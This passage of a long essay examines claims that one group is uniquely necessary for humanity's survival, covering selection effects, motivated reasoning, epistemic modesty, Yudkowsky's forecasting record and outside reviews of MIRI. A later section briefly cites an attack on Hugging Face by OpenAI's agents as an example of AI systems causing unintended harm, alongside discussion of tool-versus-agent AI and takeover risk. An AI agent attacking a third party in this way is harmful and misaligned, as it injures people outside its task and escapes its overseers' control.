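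The results from Oloram probably carry over best, because they depend only on people knowing one part of something much better than the rest. Someone who has spent ten years on one approach to AI safety knows its difficulties and successes in detail, but may think of several hundred other researchers as a single crowd. Before claiming that nobody else will do the work, a group could list the other teams and what each might achieve.

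This remedy can cause resentment. Caruso and colleagues found that, among authors who had considered their co-authors' contributions, those who claimed the most credit were the least interested in working with the same people again. They found no significant relationship among authors who had thought only about themselves. Listing everyone else's efforts may make a group's members more modest, but it may also make them notice how little some of the others have done.

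### Who founds, joins and speaks for a project

A project can end up full of people who greatly overrate it even if people in general judge it correctly. Suppose that 1,000 people each estimate how much a new research programme matters. Half guess too high and half too low, and their guesses follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. About 23 of them will overrate the programme at least a hundredfold. If only those 23 think it matters enough to leave their jobs and join, everyone on the staff will overrate it at least a hundredfold, even though all of them are sincere and none wanted a particular answer.

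An outsider who visits the office will meet 23 clever people who agree with one another, but not the other 977. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since they are there because they agree. People who lose faith in a project also tend to leave it, as Coxon and Zarkesh left Anthropic. This raises the average confidence of those who remain, even if none of them has changed their mind.

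Enthusiasts are also more likely to speak in public. Someone who has looked into a project and thinks it mildly useful has little reason to write about it, so most of what outsiders read comes from its supporters and a few determined critics.

Funding can strengthen the effect. If two groups do equally good work, but one says it may help and the other says humanity will die without it, the second gives donors a much stronger reason to pay. Donors who believe such claims will keep the groups that make them in business. The claims can also put people off, as multifoliaterose thought had happened with the Singularity Institute. Schroeder reports that people doubt colleagues who over-claim, even when those colleagues may have done extra work. But a small organisation can survive on a few wealthy believers, even if it repels many other people.

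This selection effect doesn't make the project less likely to be worthwhile, because a project that was both decisive and widely neglected would also attract only the few people who rated it highly. It means only that we learn little from their enthusiasm.

### Zhang's critique

Zhang (2021), in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*, argued that these problems were likely to be serious in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. The movement supplies much of the money and staff for work on existential risk. Zhang worked for Rethink Priorities, one of its research organisations, and included himself in the criticism.

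Motivated reasoning is reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to be true, and people often do it without noticing. Zhang quotes a consultant who estimated the cost-effectiveness of a medical device in the 1990s for a company that paid him well and never pressured him. About ten years later he reread his paper and saw that he had shaded almost every decision slightly in the device's favour. The reviewers had missed this because each estimate was reasonable on its own. Such small errors compound, so multiplying ten estimates that are each 20 per cent too favourable gives a result about six times too high.

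Zhang expected motivated reasoning to be worst where people have strong ideological reasons to want a particular answer, rarely find out whether they were right, and have little contact with respected outsiders who disagree. He thought effective altruism did badly on all three. Groups working to prevent extinction probably do worse than most, since they can't learn from experience whether their work has prevented an extinction.

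He proposed looking at the direction of people's mistakes. If they are merely careless, a second look should raise their estimates of their work's value about as often as it lowers them. If they are reasoning towards a favoured conclusion, it should usually lower them. In one of his examples, the careers charity 80,000 Hours had counted cases in which it had changed somebody's plans. When a researcher at Open Philanthropy asked some of these people in more detail what they would have done otherwise, several gave the charity a significantly smaller role than it had claimed.

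Another example is a charity that plans how to feed people after a global disaster. An outside reviewer estimated its value to be lower than the charity's own analysis had, but said the estimated impact was still pretty large and that the charity was unusual mainly for publishing figures others could check. People who judge groups by the errors they can find will judge the most open groups most harshly.

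Zhang also acknowledged that the optimizer's curse, the tendency to pick projects whose value one has overestimated, can produce the same pattern even if nobody is biased. A reviewer could distinguish bias from the optimizer's curse by checking whether the organisation also overrated the projects it rejected, which the curse wouldn't explain.

Readers offered counterexamples. A grant-maker at Open Philanthropy said that whenever he investigated a project related to AI, he concluded that it was nearly as likely to do harm as good. Someone else recalled that the Center for Applied Rationality had abandoned large parts of its early teaching after deciding that much of it had little effect. Another reader defended some bias, because nobody can show in advance that a really new project will succeed, and a founder who waited for proof would never start. That may justify founders' confidence, but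 it doesn't give donors a reason to share it.

Zhang agreed that his examples were themselves a biased selection. He thought they gave strong evidence of some motivated reasoning in the movement, but only "some probability" that it was common. A year later he added further reservations, without withdrawing the post's main argument. He accepted that he had treated the movement as a single body, although a small core made the most important decisions and had produced few, if any, of the analyses he criticised. He also accepted that he had looked only at what people did, when their worst mistakes might be things they failed to do. He didn't know of anyone who had made a better decision because of the post, and thought it had probably not been worth the time.

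### Convenient conclusions

In 2016 Gregory Lewis, a doctor active in effective altruism, named a related warning sign "surprising and suspicious convergence". In his example, a man argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When his friend replies that she cares more about human welfare, he says that giving to the opera is the best way to promote that too. He could be right, but if there are 100 places to give and the two aims are unrelated, the chance that the same one is best for both is only 1 in 100. Even if the aims are related, the best choice for one is usually not the best for the other. It is more likely that the man wanted to support the opera anyway.

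One of Zhang's readers reported starting to eat more animal products, reasoning that avoiding them used up willpower needed for more important work. The reader later realised that nearly all such rough calculations had produced the desired answer.

A mathematician who concludes that humanity's survival depends on mathematics, or a company that concludes that the safest course is to build its most profitable product, should expect similar suspicion. It helps to know whether the work or the argument for it came first. If someone left another career because an argument convinced them that this work was vital, that explains why they now do the work they think most important. If they were already doing the work when they found the argument, the match between their job and their beliefs needs more explanation. But even people who changed careers for good reasons have since acquired friends, a salary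 and a reputation that depend on those reasons.

### What hearing the claim tells a listener

Suppose that one group in 1,000 is decisive and always says so, and that 5 per cent of the other 999 also say they are decisive. About 51 groups will then make the claim, and about 50 of them will be wrong. The probability that a group making the claim is decisive is therefore about 2 per cent.

This is a considerable improvement on 1 in 1,000. The claim is 20 times as likely to come from the decisive group as from any particular one of the others, so it provides a little over four bits of evidence, but the listener needs ten to reach even odds. The result depends heavily on how often groups make the claim falsely:

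| Share of other groups that make the claim | False claims the listener hears | Chance that a group making the claim is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.2% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 50 | 2% |
| 1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 50% |

Nobody has measured what share of groups claim that humanity's survival depends on them, and the share must depend on what counts as making the claim. Many groups hint that a great deal depends on them, so a hint is almost no evidence that it does. Fewer say outright that humanity is lost without them (OpenAI and Anthropic mostly don't), so an outright statement is better evidence. But for the claim to be as likely true as false, no more than about one in 1,000 of the groups that aren't uniquely necessary could make it, and the effects of selection and funding make such a low rate hard to believe.

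A decisive group might also not know that it is decisive. Petrov could not have said a year in advance how much would depend on him. If a decisive group has only a 10 per cent chance of claiming to be decisive, and 5 per cent of other groups make the same claim, the probability that a group making it is decisive falls to about 0.2 per cent.

Confirmation from the group's other members adds little support for the claim. They joined because they believed it, so they would agree with the founder whether or not it was true. Personal sacrifice is somewhat stronger evidence, because most people who don't believe the claim wouldn't give up a high salary for it. But sincerely mistaken people would make the same sacrifice, and the evidence on bias suggests that they are a larger problem than liars.

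Evidence that doesn't come from the group is much more useful. After hearing the claim, the listener in the original example thinks the odds are about 50 to 1 against the group being decisive. If an independent reviewer then finds evidence that is 50 times as likely if the group is decisive as if it isn't, the odds become even.

### Arguments that outsiders can check

These calculations apply to a listener who has only the group's word to go on. If an astronomer who badly needs funding announces that an asteroid will hit Earth, and publishes its position each night, other astronomers can observe it and calculate the orbit themselves. Once they have, the first astronomer's motives no longer matter. Similarly, multifoliaterose's charge that Yudkowsky believed something flattering about himself could give people less reason to take his word, but it couldn't show a mistake in his arguments about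 AI.

However, checking each step separately isn't enough. The consultant's reviewers did that and found every step reasonable. A group can also present only sound arguments and leave out those against its case, without meaning to deceive anyone. A careful reader has to look for objections and alternatives that the group didn't mention, and check whether the doubtful estimates all favour the same conclusion.

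Outsiders can check some premises of a necessity claim for themselves. They can ask rival researchers whether only one kind of work will do, and count the people already doing it. A group's belief that it will succeed is harder to check, especially if the group keeps its methods secret or only its own members understand them. Outsiders must rely more on the group's word for this premise, so bias in that belief does the most damage to the claim.

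Critics have motives too. Someone who doesn't want to give money, or who works on a rival approach, may be glad to find that a group's claim is absurd. Because of the bias blind spot, they will probably notice the group's motives sooner than their own.

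## When may a group trust its own reasoning over most other people's?

A group that claims its project is uniquely necessary usually disagrees with most of the people who have heard the claim. In the 2010 discussion of the Singularity Institute, some critics thought the claim so grandiose that Yudkowsky must have made a mistake, even if they couldn't say where. He replied that they were treating a conclusion as forbidden.

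### Forbidden conclusions

multifoliaterose had argued that the modern world is too complicated for anyone to have good reason to think themselves the most important person in history, unless they have already done something that visibly changed humanity's fate. Yudkowsky objected to ruling out a belief because of what it suggests about the believer's psychology, and then working backwards to decide what the world is like. Whether highly intelligent machines would be dangerous, and whether anyone else is working on the problem, are questions about machines and researchers. He thought people should judge each premise by itself.

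multifoliaterose's rule would also fail someone who really was in that position. Suppose an asteroid will hit Earth next month and only one engineer can launch a rocket in time. Under the rule, she may believe that humanity's survival depends on her only after the rocket has worked. But she needs to believe it beforehand, or she may not bother to launch.

However, critics can count the improbability of a conclusion against its premises without ruling the conclusion out. If some premises together imply a conclusion, the chance that they are all true can't be higher than the chance that the conclusion is true. Someone who starts with a tiny prior for being among the most influential people ever, as MacAskill does, must therefore start with a probability no higher than that prior that all the premises implying it are true. This is legitimate because the prior comes from counting people, not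 from disliking arrogance, and because enough evidence can overcome it.

### Which cases are similar?

Anyone who takes the outside view has to choose a set of similar cases, called a reference class. One participant in the 2010 discussion complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with one that suits it better. The participant considered this a way of filtering the evidence, and thought it insane to argue from ignorance when you know more about the case at hand.

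The institute's critics compared it to doomsday cults and to Objectivism, the movement of clever people around the novelist Ayn Rand. A supporter instead judged Yudkowsky by his associates, noting that Bostrom had invited him to write two chapters of an academic book on global catastrophes. Another participant pointed out that religious threats differ from warnings about asteroids or AI because a religion may promise to save only its followers, whereas preventing human extinction also saves people who ignored the warnings.

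The choice of reference class can make a large difference. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 1,000 doomsday groups is right about its danger, compared with one in ten scientists who raise an early alarm. If you can't tell which class a group belongs to and give each equal weight, the chance that it is right is about 5 per cent. A critic who considers only the doomsday groups will put the chance at 0.1 per cent, about 50 times lower.

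This is a good reason to try several reference classes, and to choose them before looking at how their members did, but not to ignore similar cases altogether. Even the participant who complained about the method accepted it as a remedy for some known biases, such as underestimating how long one's own projects will take.

### When institutions leave large gains untaken

Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer in a short book, *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). According to a reader's summary, *notes on inadequate equilibria* (2017), its subject is when you can expect to do better than whatever standard answer society produces. The book adapts some ideas from economics:

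- A system is efficient, relative to you, if it already does better than you could. You probably can't predict next month's price of a major company's shares better than professional traders can.
- A system is exploitable if you can gain by outperforming it.
- A system can also be inefficient but inexploitable. You may correctly see that houses are overpriced and still have no practical way to bet against them.

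The third possibility matters because people often assume that an obvious mistake must be easy to profit from or correct. Yudkowsky thinks institutions can miss large gains for three kinds of reasons. The people who make a decision may not benefit from it. They may be unable to get reliable information that others have. Or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that nobody can improve by acting alone, as when scientists dislike a journal's high prices but must publish there because their colleagues do.

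His most striking example concerns babies who can't digest food and need nutrients through a drip. The standard American fluid got its fat from soybean oil, and some babies who depended on drip feeding developed liver disease. Baylor College of Medicine put the death rate among infants with the disease at 35 to 70 per cent. Europe had a fluid called Omegaven, made with fish oil. Doctors at Boston Children's Hospital began giving it to infants under a special programme in 2004, but American regulators didn't approve it until 2018.

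Yudkowsky considers a simpler explanation for the delay, that parents don't care very much about newborn babies. He rejects it because some parents drove for hours every month to collect Omegaven from Boston when nobody could legally sell it across state lines. He uses this to warn against lazy cynicism, because someone who sees broken institutions everywhere hasn't learned which ones are broken.

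The case is good evidence that a rich country can be very slow to adopt a promising treatment, but the medical evidence was weaker than the story suggests, and officials were not simply ignoring a proven cure. When the American regulator, the FDA, approved Omegaven, it relied on two studies that compared treated children with records of earlier patients. It acknowledged weaknesses in the studies' design and size, and said that nobody had shown that Omegaven prevents the disease.

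Specialists also found the treatment and fought for it. *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story* gives most of the credit for the approval to Kathleen Gura, a pharmacist. A parent who chose Omegaven therefore only had to recognise which specialists were right, not outthink the medical profession. Yudkowsky emphasises this difference when he compares siding with the economist Scott Sumner against the Bank of Japan to picking the winner of a long race, which is far easier than winning it. A research group that claims to be necessary is claiming that it can outdo the other specialists, not just recognise which of them are right.

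He gave a reason for thinking MIRI could do better than universities at its chosen research. Individual donors funded it, so its staff didn't have to publish constantly in the best journals and could spend years on risky problems. He reports that when he explained this to people in Europe who worked on existential risk, they took him to mean that MIRI was superior to academia. He thinks people who defer too readily are often worrying about status, treating the question "can I do better here?" as if it were "am I the sort of person who is better than a professor?"

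His reason explains why universities might neglect such work. It doesn't show that MIRI would succeed at it, and MIRI later announced that its main research programme had largely failed.

*Hero Licensing* (2017), a dialogue he posted to accompany the book, applies the same ideas to his own career. It is set in 2010, when he was writing a Harry Potter story that became very popular, and an invented critic tells him that nobody with his background should expect such success. The title is a mocking reference to the idea that you need a licence before attempting something important. But Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he knew the story had succeeded, and people whose ambitious novels failed seldom write dialogues in which the critic is right.

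### The case for deferring

Epistemic modesty means giving your own reasoning little more weight than that of equally informed people who disagree. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues for a strong version, in which your own conviction should nearly always count no more than one other such person's.

In Lewis's main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. After discussing all the evidence, Adam thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a certain tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks the chance is 40 per cent. An outsider who knows nothing about trees has no reason to favour either of them, so he should settle on about 60 per cent. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because they know everything the outsider does about each other's reliability, and the evidence doesn't support Adam's view any more strongly just because the view is his.

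Adam may feel that averaging ignores what he knows about leaves. Lewis answers that Adam's estimate of 80 per cent already reflects that knowledge, so moving the average back towards 80 would count it twice. Averaging helps more when more people are included. If 100 people make independent guesses that are wrong in random directions, their average will typically be ten times closer to the truth than a single guess.

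Averaging isn't always right, as Lewis acknowledges. Suppose you and a friend each see a different coin land heads, and each says there is a 50 per cent chance that both coins are heads. The average is 50 per cent, but when you hear your friend's answer you should move to 100, because your friend would have said zero after seeing tails. The other person's opinion matters because of what you can infer from it about the evidence.

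Philosophers call views like Lewis's conciliatory. The opposing view, called steadfast, is that you may sometimes keep your opinion when an equal disagrees. David Christensen supports conciliation with a well-known example. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets 43 dollars each while the other gets 45. If they are usually equally accurate, both should become much less confident. But if one says 450 dollars, more than the whole bill, the other doesn't have to move halfway, because that answer is plainly impossible. Defenders of the steadfast view, such as Thomas Kelly, emphasise that one friend may have reasoned better from the same evidence, and shouldn't have to give up a correct answer because the other made a mistake. However, the friend who made the mistake feels just as entitled to keep their answer.

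Philosophers also use "modesty" in a narrower sense, for doubting that your own standards of reasoning are among the most reliable available to you. Daoust's *Should Agents Be Immodest?* reports that many consider such doubt incoherent, but argues that it is permissible when people with limited abilities cooperate, as on a jury. If 11 jurors each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time if they decide independently, but only 60 per cent of the time if ten of them copy the eleventh.

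Most philosophers reject views as conciliatory as Lewis's, so his rule seems to require him to abandon it. He admits he has no neat solution, and suggests being modest on every question except whether to be modest.

### How each rule goes wrong

Lewis asks anyone who dismisses the experts, "How are you better?" Showing that economists are biased, for example, isn't enough, because amateurs may share the bias and know less economics. Even if you are less biased, the experts may be more reliable overall. And if you do show that one group of experts is worthless, other thoughtful people who have studied the subject may still disagree with you.

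Even if academic incentives are as bad as Yudkowsky believes, they don't explain why Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei doubted MIRI's strategy in 2013. All three cared about the danger and had listened to Yudkowsky's arguments.

Lewis expects that people who let themselves override the experts will do it far too often. Most cranks can explain why the establishment rejects them. He compares even the best contrarians to venture capitalists, who do better than chance but still lose most of their bets. If 100 people reject an expert consensus and five of them are right, deferring to the experts would be wrong in five cases and trusting yourself would be wrong in 95.

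Yudkowsky objects that modesty means deferring to experts whether or not they deserve trust. A parent who always defers to the local hospital does so both when it is right about a fever and when it is using the wrong drip. He would rather estimate how competent each institution is, check the result and improve with practice. He once feared that his girlfriend was having a stroke when she had a migraine, which he thinks the nurses knew all along. But he cured his dandruff with an imported antifungal shampoo, years after a dermatologist had given him a cream that didn't work. He concluded that he should trust neither his doctor nor himself without checking.

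Trusting your own reasoning over most other people's works well for dandruff, because you can see within weeks whether a shampoo worked, but groups that try to prevent extinction rarely get such feedback.

But modesty also gives little guidance when there are no suitable experts. Lewis was then working on biological catastrophes that could affect the whole world, and he had few peers to consult because the subject was so little studied. He suggests asking experts in neighbouring fields, or imagining what many reasonable people would conclude if they studied the question. It can also be unclear which experts to ask. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have denied that a bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, while the physicists in the Manhattan Project would have said it could.

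In practice the two sides are closer than they seem, though one reader of the copy Lewis posted on LessWrong, under the name Thrasymachus, warned people not to assume that Yudkowsky was attacking only this strong version of modesty. Lewis accepts that if everyone deferred, nobody would discover anything, so he separates what seems true to you from what you believe after considering everyone else's views. His model is Sumner, Yudkowsky's example of a contrarian who was right. Sumner argues for his own theory of monetary policy, but says that if he were dictator he should carry out the consensus policy instead.

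A research group could work the same way. If its members think a neglected idea would be very valuable and has a 5 per cent chance of being correct, they have a good reason to study it and needn't persuade themselves that everyone else is wrong. Reporting both figures also keeps the group from counting one person's opinion many times. If members who privately think an idea is 40 per cent likely move to 60 out of respect for their leader, a newcomer will see broad agreement that mostly reflects the leader's view. Lewis thinks the effective altruism and LessWrong communities have this problem, because they defer heavily to a few of their own thinkers while being overconfident towards outside experts.

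### Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster

People who can't judge a thinker's arguments can look at earlier predictions. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, did this after Yudkowsky announced that humanity was almost certain to fail. Garfinkel thought the danger from AI deserved extremely serious attention, but argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate of it no more weight than that of anyone else who was clever and had spent a long time on the subject. He gave six examples:

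- In 1999 Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, by 2010 at the latest, and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first.
- In 2001 he apparently thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights and little computing power to write an AI that improved itself and rapidly transformed the world.
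- By the early 2010s he thought catastrophe about 50 per cent likely, which Garfinkel considered far more than his arguments then justified.
- He relied heavily on "coherence arguments", which use theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave, and which several researchers think show little or nothing of the kind.
- He had not, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken these mistakes into account.

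Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, asked why he would publish something he knew was strongly misleading. The complaint has some force, because we can't tell from the list what share of Yudkowsky's bold predictions failed. Six failures would be a terrible record out of seven predictions but an excellent one out of 60.

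Another critic thought it unfair to use opinions that Yudkowsky held when he was barely out of his teens and had long since disowned, and pointed out that the institute had called its 2001 dates "only a guess". In late 2021 Yudkowsky had mocked his 1999 forecasts and explained that at the time he hadn't yet learned to spread his probability over a range of dates. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly supported his main conclusion, and said he might drop the example about coherence arguments. But he still thought the nanotechnology forecast was relevant, because few young people decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone, found an organisation to prevent it and say that nobody else alive can.

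The AI researcher Richard Ngo defended Yudkowsky differently. He argued that people who open up a new subject will make some bad predictions, while cautious people avoid errors by making no large claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought people should correct for this and still take his ideas more seriously than almost anyone else's. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, replied that the exact probabilities can matter a great deal. If AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic affects humanity's long-term survival in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is 50 per cent, it does so in half the cases, so the same work is 5,000 times as valuable for that purpose.

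Believing something early is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. A person can do so because they saw the evidence sooner or because they need less evidence than other people.

Some of these predictions look different in 2026. The nanotechnology forecast is still wrong, and so is the forecast that his team would build a superhuman AI. The idea of a few programmers building it in a basement looks even less plausible than it did in 2022, since the most capable systems come from large companies with huge data centres, and AI has already changed the economy without any machine taking over. The prediction that AI would speed up its own development looks much better, now that AI systems help to build their successors. But this is happening inside large organisations over months and years, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to a sudden leap by a small team.

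His early fears also look more reasonable now than they did to many people at the time. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports the general worry that capable systems will do harmful things that nobody intended, but it doesn't show that 50 per cent was the right figure in 2010, or that the coherence arguments were sound. Nobody can yet tell whether his prediction that AI will kill everyone is right.

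The 2001 forecast is the most damaging of the six to a necessity claim, because it was the only one about what his own group could do rather than about the world.

### When both sides could accept dissent

Lewis and Yudkowsky could probably agree on some conditions under which a group may reject the majority's opinion. The group should be able to explain how other people came to be mistaken, and the explanation should be specific enough to test. For example, "Academics need frequent publications, so they avoid problems that take ten years" can be tested by checking whether academics do avoid such problems. "People can't face the truth" is too vague, since it would explain any disagreement. The explanation also shouldn't apply equally to the group itself.

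A group has more reason to trust its own reasoning when few other people have examined the question, as was the case with AI safety in 2010. The group should also claim no more than its advantage supports. For example, better incentives might let it make progress on a neglected problem without making it likely to solve the whole problem alone.

If the group thinks it has evidence that other people lack, Lewis recommends publishing it and seeing whether experts change their minds. He also passes on a suggestion for a fair test, in which a sceptic and a believer hire an expert to read the argument. The believer pays unless the expert moves significantly towards the believer's view. Groups that keep their best arguments secret can't pass this test, even if they have good reasons for secrecy.

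Finally, the group should have correctly predicted things that most people didn't expect. If it predicts something that its own theory makes 80 per cent likely and the majority's theory makes 20 per cent likely, a success multiplies the odds favouring its theory over the majority's by four, and a failure divides them by four. Five independent successes of this kind multiply the odds by about 1,000. This only works if the group writes its predictions down in advance and publishes the failures as well.

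A group can meet these conditions for some premises of a necessity claim and not for others. MIRI met them fairly well for its claim that AI is dangerous. It explained why hardly anyone was studying the problem and published its arguments, and many researchers came to share at least some of its concern. It has no comparable record of correctly predicting what its own research would achieve.

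## How have outsiders tested such a claim?

Between 2012 and 2019, sceptical funders examined MIRI several times and published their conclusions. They first advised donors not to give to MIRI and later gave it millions of dollars, but they never accepted that humanity needed its research to survive.

### Karnofsky's review

People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He raised three main objections to the institute's argument that the world needed a theory of how to make AI friendly.

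Karnofsky began by supposing that the institute built a machine far more intelligent than people, gave it goals that seemed friendly, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the reasoning. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where people often prove that a system is secure and later find that the proof was wrong or that they had defined "secure" wrongly. The institute would be risking the world on a complicated theory that nobody had tested by experiment.

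His second objection was that AI might not need goals. Google Maps scores many routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky called software like this a tool. An agent would choose the best route and then drive there. He thought that nearly all software could run as a tool, and that an AI far more intelligent than people probably could too. Such a tool might help people solve the problem of friendliness, which would make any earlier theory worthless. The institute assumed in its papers that the AI would be an agent. Karnofsky thought the institute's work would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, but that any effect would be harmful, because the work encouraged people to build the more dangerous kind of AI.

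He also thought it over 90 per cent likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly AI would prove meaningless or irrelevant. Making an AI intelligent and making it helpful might turn out to be the same job, or less advanced AI might change the world beyond recognition first. He compared some of the institute's work to trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

Karnofsky doubted the organisation as well as its argument. He thought a group with such important claims should have won more impressive endorsements. Its best-known supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, didn't seem to share its views. Its staff appeared to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw none of the achievements he would expect if they were, such as successful businesses or major prizes. He worried that a group with this belief would blame its critics' poor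 reasoning for any failure to persuade them, and so would never improve its arguments. He was also bothered by a theft of $118,803, more than a fifth of the institute's budget for the year.

Some supporters told him that the institute deserved money even if its arguments were weak and its staff unimpressive, because so much was at stake. He rejected this for the same reasons that he adjusted high but shaky estimates, and pointed out that Yudkowsky and Vassar rejected it too.

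Other people supported the institute because nobody else was working on the problem. A comment on GiveWell's blog (2010) had already described "an enormous gulf" between caring about extinction and supporting the charities that try to prevent it. Karnofsky suggested that donors who cared about the danger could save their money in a fund for reducing such risks. They could then offer the money to a better group if one appeared, and the existing group would have a reason to improve.

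This is good advice if there is plenty of time. One reader asked him to describe an organisation that would meet his standards, and to estimate how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if the institute's donors saved their money. Anyone who withholds money from the only group in a field ought to have an answer, because if the danger arrives before a better group does, the savings will have achieved nothing.

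Karnofsky also said what might change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies that the institute had officially approved, and said that more impressive achievements or endorsements might persuade him too.

### The institute's reply

Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director about six months earlier, read a draft of the review. He generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. The complaints about its past management were correct. Until September 2011 it had no strategic plan, no working database of its donors and no list of the research problems it was studying, and it had ignored its accountant's recommendations. Three or four people now checked its bank accounts regularly. When Muehlhauser phoned the institute's advisers after taking over, most told him that nobody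 there had ever asked them for advice.

Yudkowsky replied that these improvements could not have happened without more funding. Muehlhauser disagreed, since most of them had cost very little and came from a beginner's guide to running a charity. He blamed "a gap in general rationality". Yudkowsky later clarified that he had meant that donors kept the organisation going until it found somebody who could run it, since he knew he couldn't.

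A reader who had seen inside several other charities said that many of them take years to learn such things. If so, the institute was no worse than a typical small charity, but being the one group that can save the world would require more than that.

The institute had a better answer on tools and agents. Muehlhauser argued that people would have strong incentives to build agents because agents are powerful, so even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. He and Yudkowsky also thought that tools had hidden dangers, and that finding them required the same experts the institute hoped to recruit. These experts wouldn't be committed to one design for a friendly AI, because part of their job would be to decide which approaches were worth pursuing.

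Muehlhauser also wrote that if somebody started an organisation that was better at reducing the risk and just as flexible, the institute should probably close and try to pass on its donors and best people. Someone who thought the institute irreplaceable would be unlikely to plan for this. He added that reforming the institute was probably easier than starting a new one. This may have been true, but one would also expect its director to think so.

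Karnofsky answered that Muehlhauser had shown how good it would be to solve the problem, but not how likely a donor was to be able to help. He also thought the institute had made itself harder to assess by describing its mission more broadly. If a group promises a particular theory, donors can compare it with others working on that theory and see whether it delivers. If a group promises to reduce the risk from AI in whatever way seems best, donors have to trust its judgement, so it needs a more impressive record.

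### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Four years later, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he now took the risk from AI much more seriously. He explained why at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

In 2012 he had assumed that any subject this important must have experts, and that if they weren't endorsing MIRI's arguments, they probably had strong objections that they hadn't bothered to publish. He guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of these objections. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He gradually came to believe that most researchers had no particular objection to MIRI's arguments, but either weren't interested or didn't want to look foolish by discussing them.

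Karnofsky thought Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had much the same message as MIRI, though clearer, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead it got a good deal of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed there was a problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. None of the AI researchers he came across used his own argument about tools. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

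He mistakenly treated silence as disagreement. Suppose that experts with a strong objection to an unusual idea keep quiet 90 per cent of the time, and those who have never thought about it keep quiet 99 per cent of the time. Silence is almost equally likely in both cases, so it is hardly any evidence against the idea. An outsider can learn much more by asking a few experts to read the argument and say exactly where it goes wrong.

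Karnofsky also became less confident that AI would come as a tool. The most exciting new methods seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and made it very hard to see why a system did what it did. He had thought that people rarely achieve much without frequent feedback on their work, but after reading some history he decided that a few thinkers had done well by careful reasoning alone. He thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in changing his mind.

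Karnofsky now believed that the danger was real and that MIRI had seen it early, but neither belief settled whether MIRI's mathematical research would help.

### Experts read the papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky by then ran, asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers, including Amodei and Steinhardt, shared the reviewing with seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who managed Open Philanthropy's work on AI, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and how it might make AI safer.

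This research, which MIRI called "agent foundations", aimed to describe from first principles how an ideal AI would reason and make decisions. Four of the results concerned uncertainty about matters that logic already settles. For example, logic determines whether the billionth digit of pi is a 5, but someone who hasn't calculated it should put the chance at about 1 in 10. Standard probability theory can't easily represent this uncertainty, because in it an ideal reasoner is certain of everything that follows from what it knows.

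The other result, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerned programs that replace themselves with new versions. Ideally, such a program would first prove that it could trust the new version's reasoning. But Kurt Gödel showed that a sufficiently powerful, consistent logical system can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't fully verify the reasoning of an exact copy of itself. To get round this, Fallenstein and Kumar gave each version one fewer level of assumptions than the version before it. A program with ten levels can check a successor with nine, which can check one with eight, and so on.

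Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) quotes an outside expert who admired this paper. The expert estimated that only about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately, and that universities could train a few more each year but mostly taught other subjects. This is good evidence that the people who wrote the paper would have been hard to replace, but it doesn't show that their work was necessary. The two advisers who reviewed the paper doubted that the problem would matter in practice, because they expected real AI systems to learn to reason from experience rather than by proving theorems.

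Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that MIRI had no plans to build an AI out of theorem provers, and used logic because it was the best tool available for studying how a system can reason about itself. He argued that if the exact version of a method doesn't work, a rough approximation probably won't work well either. He thought the underlying disagreement was about how hard it would be to make AI safe without understanding how it reasons. He was also more hopeful than the advisers that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

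Open Philanthropy's reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive, apart from Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. They compared the combined output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally didn't believe that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They thought this especially unlikely if people developed very powerful AI within 20 years using deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems.

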